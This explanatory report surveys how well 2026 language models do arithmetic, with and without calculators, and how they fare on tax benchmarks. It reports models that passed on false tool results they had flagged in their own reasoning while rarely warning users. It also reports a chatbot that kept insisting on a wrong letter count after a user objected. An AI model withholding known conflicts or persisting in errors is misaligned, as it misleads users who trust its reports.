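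The units digit provides weaker evidence, because three quarters of the products were even and the model tended to produce even digits in that column anyway. In the two highest columns, the ten thousands and hundred thousands, most wrong digits were off by one, which suggests a faulty carry.

The pattern may be limited to one family of models. It was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%), and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models track a digit's parity (odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. That would fit the two-position "dial" that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, but Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, not their internal states.

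They also checked whether the errors clustered where the carry was hard to judge, as Wen and colleagues had found for addition. Products that involved more carrying were wrong more often, but for two-digit multiplications, the curve that describes addition errors fitted worse than a flat line.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. On a bill of £4,042, that would be an error of about £44, which is too small to catch with a rough estimate.

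### What 2026 models can do without tools

Sources in this field keep repeating old results, including two claims that do not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the study by Bai and colleagues, says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, lists rapid failure on larger numbers as a fundamental weakness, based on papers from 2023 and 2024.

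The best evidence comes from *Sketchpad*, in which Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models the same 220 problems, 20 for each size of number, and asked for the exact integer. The leading models ran at a high reasoning setting, with no calculator or code interpreter, and could generate up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 at each size for six of the models.

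| Model | Sums, 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

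GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits or on products of two 20-digit numbers, which are far larger than anything on an invoice or a tax return. At 300 digits, each got one or two sums wrong.

Many of the low scores in the table reflect missing answers, not wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens before finishing in nine of its 13 failures, and the open-weight models did so in most of theirs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their seven wrong totals had between 1 and 637 wrong digits and were what Mohsenvand calls silent errors, because they looked just like the correct totals.

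A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 close carries, so by the formula, a model that gets 1% of close carries wrong would get only about 15% of such sums right. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 right. Even if close carries caused all of its errors, it would be getting only about one in 4,000 of them wrong.

Perfect scores on samples this small leave some doubt. Each of the three leading models correctly answered all 180 problems with sums under 300 digits, but a model with a true error rate of 1.7% would do that about one time in twenty. Each problem also involved only two numbers, so the results don't show how well the models total a long column of expenses.

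An informal test found a similar pattern. In June 2026, an update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all seven multiplications correctly in all five attempts. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Other recent models did worse, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10 of 35 answers right. In the 2025 round, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, the average score fell from 96% on 12 × 12 to 66% on a four-digit multiplication and zero on the nine-digit one.

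That zero is unreliable because the test's own answer was wrong. The product has 18 digits, and the JavaScript program that marked the answers had rounded it. The update corrected the figure, but nobody reran the older models.

Accuracy varies widely between models when they answer without reasoning first. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models multiply four-digit numbers this way. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. Someone who knows only that such an answer came from a 2026 model therefore knows little about how far to trust it. Mohsenvand let the leading models reason on every problem, so the scores in that study don't apply to instant answers from the same models.

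More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 at its minimal and high thinking levels on tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Going from minimal to high raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer numbers but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. The model also used about 21 times as many tokens at the high level. These scores cover tasks such as rounding and counting digits as well as arithmetic, so they aren't directly comparable with Mohsenvand's.

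The quality of the written steps matters too. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared versions of a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from three successive stages of training. On two-, four- and six-digit sums, only the final version was significantly more accurate with written steps than without them, by 6.2 percentage points. That comparison covered only completed answers, and the final version often failed to finish six-digit sums. Dalton then gave each version steps written by another and asked for the total. Steps from the final version led to the most accurate totals, whichever version finished the sum.

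Tests of plain sums also miss some kinds of mistake. Ni describes models that rank 9.11 above 9.9, apparently because 11 is larger than 9, and models that leave out the minus sign when they subtract a larger number from a smaller one. A model's score on plain sums is also a poor guide to how well it would handle the figures in a letter or a report. Of the models Ni tested, GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score on isolated number tasks but the highest, 84.8%, on arithmetic set in a passage of text.

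### Why a system that proves theorems can still get a sum wrong

Bolton and colleagues note that by October 2026, AI systems had resolved several conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. That month, the leading models still made mistakes in some 300-digit sums. Both can be true because mistakes affect the search for a proof very differently from a long routine calculation.

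A system that searches for a proof can make many attempts and use a proof checker such as Lean to discard the ones that don't work. People can also often repair a small mistake in a proof without changing its conclusion. But a model that writes out a 300-digit total has to get every digit right, usually on the first attempt.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculated how much difference checking can make. They considered a system that checks each step, tries again if the result fails the check and keeps the first result that passes. Let N be the number of steps and R the maximum number of attempts at each. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability α, the chance of getting every step right is at least

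[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

In a hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, a check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of the results that pass are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system has a more than 95% chance of completing the task correctly, and it needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If half of the attempts are actually wrong and nothing checks them, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is practically zero.

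Extra attempts can't make up for a poor check. If 1% of the results that pass are wrong, the formula guarantees no more than 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, however often the system retries. A proof checker lets through almost no false steps, so even an unreliable source of ideas can yield reliable proofs. A model can check its own addition, but it may repeat or overlook a mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol had plenty of tokens left when it gave its three wrong totals.

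Unfamiliar procedures make the problem worse. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models worked through circuits step by step without tools. At a depth of 15, one model got 10 out of 10 right and the other got 6 out of 10. At a depth of 127, each got 3 out of 100. Accuracy falls much less on long addition, which is common in textbooks and online, as GPT-6.1 Sol's results on 1,000-digit sums show.

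Mohsenvand also proved that when a model reads its own earlier steps, as it does in written-out reasoning, no finite set of tests can guarantee that it will always be correct, because an error might appear only in a text longer than any tested. Such errors may never occur, but a score of 20 out of 20, or even 20,000 out of 20,000, gives only an estimate of how the model will do on the next sum.

Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by showing the model very little. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that got 23 of the 220 problems right by itself. For addition, an ordinary program shows the model an image of one column, with a carry and two digits, and the model gives its sum. The carry is either 1 or blank, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible images. Multiplication, division and the other procedures bring the total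 to 2,446.

After training on these images, the model got every one of them right. It therefore can't make a mistake on a sum of any length, as long as the surrounding program shows it the right columns in the right order. In this setup, the small model solved all 220 problems, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Each step takes about a tenth of a second on a laptop.

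## Does giving the model a calculator solve the problem?

In commercial chatbots, the model usually handles the conversation and passes individual calculations to a program, which is the reverse of Mohsenvand's system. This solves the arithmetic problem, but researchers have found mistakes in every other part of the job, from working out what to calculate to reporting the result.

### The model writes the sum and a program runs it

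Luyu Gao and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2022 and called it program-aided language models. The model writes its reasoning as a short program, which a Python interpreter runs to get the answer.

GitHub Next, a research group at the software company GitHub, tried a similar method on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In *GPT-4 with Calc*, the model first reads the question and, instructed not to answer yet, writes code for any calculation that might help. An interpreter runs the code. The model then receives the question, the code and the results, and writes the answer.

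GPT-4 alone got 76 of 153 plain calculations wrong, but with the code it got them all right. On 14 financial problems, such as mortgages and rates of return, its mistakes fell from ten to two. Date calculations hardly improved, going from three mistakes in ten to two. On 2,303 word puzzles, the error rate fell from 11% to 6.2%. Some of these sets are too small to give reliable rates, but the method worked best on pure arithmetic, as it has in larger tests of newer models.

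### One word problem from start to finish

One of GitHub Next's questions asks how many years it takes for something growing at 30% a year to double. Each year multiplies the amount by 1.3, so the answer is the value of t for which 1.3^t = 2:

t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.64

GitHub Next gives 2.53 years as a typical wrong answer from a model without a tool. A model with a tool has to complete six steps.

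| Step | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question | Growth of 30% a year, time to double | The model takes 30% as the growth over the whole period |
| Choose the formula | ln 2 / ln 1.3 | It uses ln 2 / 0.3, which gives 2.31 |
| Decide to call | It requests a calculation | It answers directly and gets 2.53 |
| Write the expression | `np.log(2 / 1) / np.log(1 + 0.3)` | It types 30 for 0.3, which gives 0.20 |
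| **Run the expression** | **2.6419267958111403** | **Nothing, apart from rounding or a fault in the tool** |
| Copy the result | "approximately 2.64 years" | It drops or changes a digit |

Running the expression is the only exact step, because the model generates everything else token by token. Even in that step, Python rounds decimals after about 16 digits, though it keeps whole numbers exact at any length.

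The program also can't check whether the formula suits the question. If the model enters ln 2 / 0.3, the program correctly returns 2.31, even though the formula is wrong for the question. Sometimes the right formula depends on how the question is interpreted. If the growth is added once a year, as interest is on some savings accounts, the amount is 1.69 times the original after two years and 2.197 times after three, so it first passes double at the end of the third year. The model has to decide from the wording whether the answer is 2.64 or 3 years.

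GitHub Next's method always instructed GPT-4 to write code, so the model couldn't make a mistake in deciding whether to use a tool. Newer systems often leave that decision to the model.

### Bare calculations and word problems

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a calculator helps when the model has to use it. They gave seven models three sets of problems. The first had 1,000 products of two to seven numbers, each with up to four digits. The second had 1,000 squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. The third had 1,319 word problems from GSM-Hard, a dataset that Gao and colleagues made by putting large numbers into school-level questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, first without the calculator and then with it.

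| Model | Products | Squares | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 100 | 81 → 100 | 72 → 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90 → 100 | 11 → 100 | 66 → 64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 62 → 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 59 → 55 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 31 → 29 | 0 → 66 | 52 → 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 2 |

With the calculator, four of the six models got perfect or almost perfect scores on bare calculations. On word problems, only GPT-5.5 improved, by three percentage points, and it still got a quarter of them wrong. The other five models' scores fell by between 2 and 24 points. The scores alone don't show which step caused the remaining mistakes. Wu and colleagues also limited each response to 512 tokens, so some models may have been cut off before they finished.

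The two weakest models did worse with a calculator. Llama 3.2 3B got 17% of the products right by itself and none when it had to use the tool. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model often failing to use the calculator, even on problems it couldn't solve alone. Small models have the most to gain from a calculator but may be the least able to write a valid request and use the reply.

### Getting the result into the answer

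A language model copies a number in the same way as it writes anything else, so even this simple step can go wrong. When Bie and colleagues tested addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy did not drop markedly as the numbers grew towards 100 digits. It usually wrote a short Python script for the sum. Its remaining mistakes were the skipped calls and miscopied totals already mentioned.

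Gemini 2.5 appears to write one digit per token, so copying a 100-digit total takes about 100 correct choices in a row. If the chance of a slip were one in 10,000 at each digit, a figure chosen only for illustration, the model would miscopy about 1% of 100-digit totals but only 0.05% of five-digit ones. For everyday amounts, the greater risk is probably that the model doesn't call the tool at all. Software can avoid the copying step by displaying the program's output next to the model's reply. GitHub Next suggested showing users both the code and its results, so that someone could check the calculation later.

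### When code takes the place of reasoning

Access to code can also change how a model approaches a problem. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition-level maths problems that a program can help solve but can't solve alone. They gave 1,000 of these to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with and without a code interpreter.

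With code, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, rising from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini lost slightly. For solutions with correct final answers, the researchers then asked GPT-5 which version was better reasoned. It chose the version without code for every model except o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, though the average split across all seven was only 52.4% to 47.6%.

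The types of mistake also changed. Arithmetic and algebra slips became less common, but in nearly all the models, errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. In a typical case, a model asked to find the minimum of an expression tries many values in Python and reports the smallest result. That answer may well be right, but the model never shows that no smaller one exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia". They checked 70 solutions that their measures had marked as especially suspicious and found it in 54% of them.

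The effect on reasoning was small on average, and the researchers had chosen problems likely to produce it. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the models tested. The effect hardly matters for adding up invoices, because there is no proof to skip. It matters when someone asks for the cheapest loan or the best date to retire, because a program that tries a few dozen options returns the best of those, even if the model left out a better one.

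Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its output only as hints had mixed results. The judge preferred the model's new solutions to its old ones 52.7% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored without code.

### Does the model call when it needs to?

A calculator doesn't help a model that answers without using it. To measure how often this happens, a researcher first has to establish when a model needs the calculator. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* that this depends on the model as well as the question, since a strong model may easily do a multiplication that a weak one gets wrong.

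They had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, at a temperature of 0.7. If all ten answers were right, they counted the tool as unnecessary for that model and question; otherwise, they counted it as necessary. This is a strict standard. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 60%, of getting it right ten times in a row, so they would count the tool as necessary about 40% of the time.

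The researchers applied the test to 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from one-step additions to multi-digit multiplications and long expressions with brackets. They used four small open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Then they gave each model an optional calculator and compared the problems where the model used the calculator with the problems where it needed one.

| Model | Called when it needed to | Called when it didn't need to | Choices that didn't match need |
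|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 of 578 (76%) | 1,526 of 3,422 (45%) | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 of 834 (30%) | 481 of 3,166 (15%) | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 419 of 1,623 (26%) | 335 of 2,377 (14%) | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 526 of 2,085 (25%) | 600 of 1,915 (31%) | 54.0% |

The last column adds together unnecessary calls, which waste a little time and money, and missing calls, which leave the user with an unreliable figure. Qwen3-8B had the second-highest rate of mismatches, but nearly all of them were unnecessary calls, and it missed a needed call on only 3.5% of the problems. Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate but skipped 70% of the calls it needed. Someone who cares mainly about correct totals would be better off with Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone than on those it couldn't.

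### A signal that doesn't lead to a call

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained one probe to predict from a model's internal state whether the model needed the calculator for a question, and another to predict whether it would call the calculator. On arithmetic, the need probe worked fairly well for most models, and the call probe worked well for nearly all.

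Each probe finds a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. The need looks greater along one direction, and a call looks more likely along the other. If the need determined the call, the two directions should be nearly the same. They partly lined up in some middle layers of the Qwen models, but they were almost at right angles in the late layers, just before the model picks the first token of its reply. Those layers still contained information about need, but it had little connection with the choice.

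The researchers also traced individual questions through two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the mismatches, the probe correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's prediction was very confident. They call this a gap between knowing and doing.

"Knowing" is a strong word for this, because a probe might do well on arithmetic just by detecting long numbers. Longer expressions are harder, so the difficulty is often plain from the question. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point to explain why their need probes did worse on factual questions, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty.

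In a further test, the researchers connected the need probe to the software that picks the tokens. If the probe predicted a need, the software forced the model to begin a tool call. Otherwise, it blocked the call. On arithmetic problems that the probe was not trained on, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar signal in six Qwen and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their tasks included arithmetic, factual questions and procedures such as tracing a computer program. Their probe ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

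### Too many calls or too few?

The models that Sun and colleagues tested mostly called tools too often. With no special instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, almost two per task. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, but often on tasks where they were needed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each one-call reduction in its average per task. Llama-3.3-70B, however, cut its calls with almost no loss of accuracy.

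Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them and made others much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would use a tool and then never produced a valid request. In the six-step chain, it correctly decided to use a tool but still didn't call it.

Sun and colleagues had more success when they used the probe to start the model's reply with a short sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, on average across the models.

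Larger commercial models also make unnecessary calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. With tools available, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on its simple problems fell from 98.0% to 86.5%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.3% to 95.0%. On the problems that were hard for each model, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 62.9%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 11.2% to 17.0%.

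Zeng and colleagues suggest that needless calls clutter the text from which a model reasons. This may partly explain the drop for Gemini 3, which made 0.86 calls per simple problem. It fits GPT-5.2 less well, because that model made only 0.10 calls per simple problem. At most one attempt in ten therefore included a call, and calls would have had to turn more than 40% of those attempts from right to wrong to account for the whole drop. The change of prompt may also have contributed, and so may the way the researchers sorted the problems, because problems chosen for a high score on one round of attempts tend to score a little lower on the next.

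They also suggest that models overuse tools because developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers without penalizing extra calls. In one training run, the number of calls grew by 65%. When Zeng and colleagues changed the reward to account for calls too, two models made 60.7% and 66.7% fewer of them and remained about as accurate.

### Do these findings conflict?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they can do alone, while Cheng and Sun and their colleagues find that the models' internal states reflect it quite well. These findings seem to conflict, but Zeng and colleagues based their conclusion on how often the models called a tool and did not examine their internal states. A model with no signal of need and a model that doesn't act on its signal could behave identically, so the call counts are compatible with both accounts.

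Wu and colleagues' results fit the second account better. They asked each model whether it needed help, and also trained a small network to predict the need from each open model's internal state. For most of those open models, the network's predictions were more accurate than the model's own replies.

The disagreement over whether models use the calculator too often or too rarely has as much to do with the test as with the model. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 28% of Cheng and colleagues' problems and on at least 97% of the problems in each of Wu and colleagues' arithmetic sets. The two teams used different problems and different software to give the model the calculator. A claim that a model "overuses" or "underuses" tools is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another product.

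For GPT-5.5, the newest model in these four studies, the choice of when to use the calculator made little difference to arithmetic. When free to choose, it used the calculator on 66% of Wu and colleagues' products and on all of the squares, and it scored 100% on both sets. It used the calculator on 29% of the word problems and scored 73%. Choosing perfectly when to use it would have raised that score only to 76%, so most of the remaining mistakes had some other cause.

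### A question that never reached the stronger model

Some products also have to choose between models, and the same kind of failure can occur there. In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It said three instead of four, and kept saying three after it had spelled out the word and Husk had objected several times.

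Landymore (2026) reported the exchange for the news site Futurism in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. The voice had told Husk that its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee cited in the article said it was an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate a question to a more powerful model but hadn't done so here. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published five days before the Futurism article, describes this ability to pass harder reasoning to other models and tools. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections didn't trigger the delegation, and the employee called this a "good point".

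A program can do the count in one line, `"seventeen".count("e")`, which returns 4. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk had already asked GPT-Live-1 the same question in July, just after its release, and it answered two. Such clips show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* that OpenAI released improvements to ChatGPT Voice on 23 September, so the product may have changed since the clips were recorded.

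### When the tool returns a wrong number

The program may still return the wrong result. An interpreter rarely makes arithmetic mistakes, but the code it runs may be faulty, like the spreadsheet formula that missed an invoice. Someone then has to notice that the figure looks wrong.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether models would notice. They gave 14 models 300 calculations, such as divisions, logarithms and powers, along with a tool for running code. After each successful run, they secretly replaced every number o in the output with

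o′ = ± o × (1 + p/100) or o′ = ± o ÷ (1 + p/100)

In the milder version, p lay between 1 and 100, and the sign of the output was also reversed in half of the problems. If the true output was 2.642 and p was 20, the model might receive 3.170, 2.202 or either of these with a minus sign.

On average, the models gave the false number 35.5% of the time. When p was between 101 and 10,000, which made the result at least twice as large or less than half the size, they still did so 24.5% of the time. The rate for milder errors ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B and 8.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 mini got 93.1% of the problems right without any tool, yet gave the false result in 48.8% of cases.

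Some of this trust is reasonable, because a calculator is normally far more reliable than a model's own arithmetic. For that reason, Yang and colleagues also looked at only the problems that a model had solved correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The models gave the false output instead of the right answer in 33.5% of those cases, and in roughly half of them when the false output kept the correct sign.

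The models often produced evidence of the problem but gave the false number anyway. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models gave the false number, 88% and 96% of the reasoning traces included a mention of a conflict. The correct value appeared in the reasoning in 73% and 64% of those runs. This resembles the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, except that here the information was written out. Users would seldom have learned of the conflict, since across the tests of code and web search, the models included a warning in only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false information, or 1.5% excluding one model that gave warnings unusually often.

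Six models adopted 40.2% of false results that came from their own tool calls, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them in the prompt. The two situations differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models are more likely to adopt a result because it comes from a tool rather than a person.

It is unclear whether the largest models would be as easily misled by false calculations, because Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two similar models only on web search. All four adopted about half of the false search results. That figure may not apply to code, because search results can legitimately correct a model's outdated knowledge, whereas the result of a division never changes.

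Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little. They adopted 30.4% of the false results from code, down from 40.2%. When the code's output was correct, their accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

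## What goes wrong when the figures matter, as in tax, finance and medicine?

You can't tell from a wrong tax bill, drug dose or pension figure alone whether the mistake was in the facts, the rules or the arithmetic. Several recent tests record enough detail to separate these causes, at least roughly.

### A correct sum under the wrong rule

In July 2025, Bock, Molisee and colleagues at Column Tax, a tax software company, published *TaxCalcBench*, a set of 51 fairly simple US federal tax returns for invented taxpayers. To try to test the calculation alone, they gave each model all the facts it needed in a structured file and had it fill in the main lines of the return. A conventional tax program supplied the correct answers.

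The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every marked line right on 32.35% of the returns. Claude Opus 4 did so on 27.45%, and the two smaller models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of individual lines right, but each line feeds into later ones, so a single mistake can make the rest of the return wrong.

When the researchers accepted any line within $5 of the correct amount, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 51.96%. Much of that difference came from one mistake. In one return, the taxpayer had a taxable income of $26,000, and Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets for that person's filing status:

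$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789

The model's arithmetic is right, so a calculator would have confirmed its answer. The answer is still wrong, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tells people with taxable incomes under $100,000 to use a printed table. For any income from $26,000 up to $26,050, the table gives $2,792, which is the tax on the midpoint, $26,025.

Bock and colleagues also report calculation errors in most of the attempted returns, but they use the term broadly. In their main example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to express an income of $28,125 as a percentage of the federal poverty level. It divided by $15,060 and got the quotient right, 186.75%, but the form required a poverty level of $14,580, which gives about 193%. The model also mixed up the lines of the form. In other returns, models misjudged who qualified for a tax credit. The paper gives no separate count of plain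 arithmetic slips, but its worked examples mostly involve wrong rules and wrong inputs.

### Tax agents in 2026

Newer tests let models look up the law and use a calculator. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), updated on 4 September, 18 models researched 193 questions of the kind a company's tax department handles. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each answer, averaging about 24 items, and a language model marked the answers. The scores below are the best that any model achieved in each category.

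| Category | Best score |
|---|---|
| Numbers & Calculations | 87.97% |
| Rule & Source Lookup | 81.29% |
| Current & Temporal Analysis | 81.21% |
| Fact-Pattern Analysis | 79.29% |
| Forms & Filings | 73.18% |
| Controversy & Precedence Analysis | 71.08% |

Nearly every model scored highest on Numbers & Calculations, although the weakest scored only 54.9%. Points lost in this category are not necessarily arithmetic errors, because it includes finding the right percentages, thresholds and due dates.

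These scores give partial credit, except that an answer gets nothing if it misses an essential item. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.64% overall, but only 49.22% of its answers satisfied the whole checklist. Small risks of error add up over a long checklist, as they do over a long calculation. A model with a 97% chance of satisfying each of 24 independent items would satisfy all of them only 48% of the time. Vals AI attributes much of the gap to omissions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 wrote the shortest answers and gave complete ones least often, at 20.7% and 21.8% of the time.

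One published question is about how New York and California treat a tax credit that a partnership passes on to its partners. It involves almost no arithmetic, yet twelve of the 18 models scored zero. Eleven of those twelve failed the same essential item, about a partner who receives credits from more than one partnership.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, is closer to the work of preparing a personal return. It has 55 invented cases for the 2025 tax year, with some of the facts left out. The model has to identify what is missing and request it from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question. It then fills in a workbook, with access to IRS guidance and a 30-minute limit.

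Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest rate among nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the final outcome of the return (81.8%) and on individual key fields (91.9%). These results are much better than those from 2025, and the task looks harder, but the two benchmarks use different cases and marking.

DAPLab can trace each wrong field to a tax issue, because its correct returns come from 3,142 small rules that an accountant checked against official sources. The strongest models' mistakes clustered in a few issues. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. The taxpayer only has to subtract 7.5% of income from the eligible expenses, so the difficulty probably lies in deciding which expenses are eligible. Access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of fully correct cases by 7.3 percentage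 points, which also suggests that incomplete knowledge of the rules was part of the problem.

### Right once and right five times in a row

An accountant who prepares hundreds of returns needs a method that works every time. Rivet's *TaxBench*, from an accounting firm that builds its own AI tools, therefore gives each model one score for its chance of a correct answer on the first attempt and another for its chance of five correct answers in a row. If the attempts are independent, the second score is the first raised to the fifth power.

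On tax calculations, GPT-5.5 got 73.3% right at the first attempt, and 0.733⁵ is about 21%. Rivet lists 21.1%.

The firm's other figures fit the same rule, which suggests that it calculated them from the first-attempt scores. If so, the figures depend on every question being equally hard. If GPT-5.5 instead always got the same 73.3% of the questions right and the rest wrong, it would succeed five times in a row on 73.3% of the questions. With the same average accuracy, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between 21% and 73%, and Rivet's method gives the lowest possible value.

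A case from Rivet's practice shows why repeated attempts may not be independent. A client was about to sell shares that qualified for a federal tax exemption and wanted to know whether New York honoured it. It does, but three AI chatbots gave the opposite answer, and the client began pricing a move out of the state. Asking again would have been little help, because all three had given the same wrong answer.

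Rivet also gives an example of models using a wrong rule in a simple calculation. A parent with an income of $28,050 pays $15,000 for the care of one child and asks how large a tax credit to expect. Only $3,000 of the cost counts, and the rate at that income is 28%, so the credit is $840. Many models apply the limit correctly but use 20%, the rate for higher incomes, and answer $600.

### Turning tax law into a program

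Because so many mistakes involve rules, a calculator that handles only numbers doesn't solve most of the problem. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used a program to handle the rules as well as the arithmetic. They used Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and then asks a question. The Prolog engine searches for a chain of rules that leads from the facts to an answer.

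For a tax case, the model reads a description such as "Alice married Bob in 2015 and earned $50,000 in 2017" and rewrites it as formal facts. The engine then works out which rules apply and calculates the tax. If the program fails to run within ten seconds, the system gives no answer and the case goes to a human expert. An auditor can follow every step that led to the result.

The researchers tested this on 100 invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of US tax law. In one version, the model translated both the law and the facts of the case. In another, people had already translated the law, and the model saw five similar cases with their translations. Each cell in the table gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered cases.

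| Model | Model alone | Model translates law and facts | People have translated the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

When the models had to translate both the law and the case, the program reduced the number of wrong answers for all three, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also gave fewer right ones. The human translation of the law made a larger difference. With it, GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5, although GPT-4.1 had been far behind when working alone. The engine followed the translated rules exactly, so the remaining mistakes came from turning the case into formal facts.

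Errors fell further when the system accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1 reached it both alone and through the translated law. The system then gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, and left 53 cases to an expert. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system with a true error rate of 6% would get 47 answers in a row right about 5% of the time.

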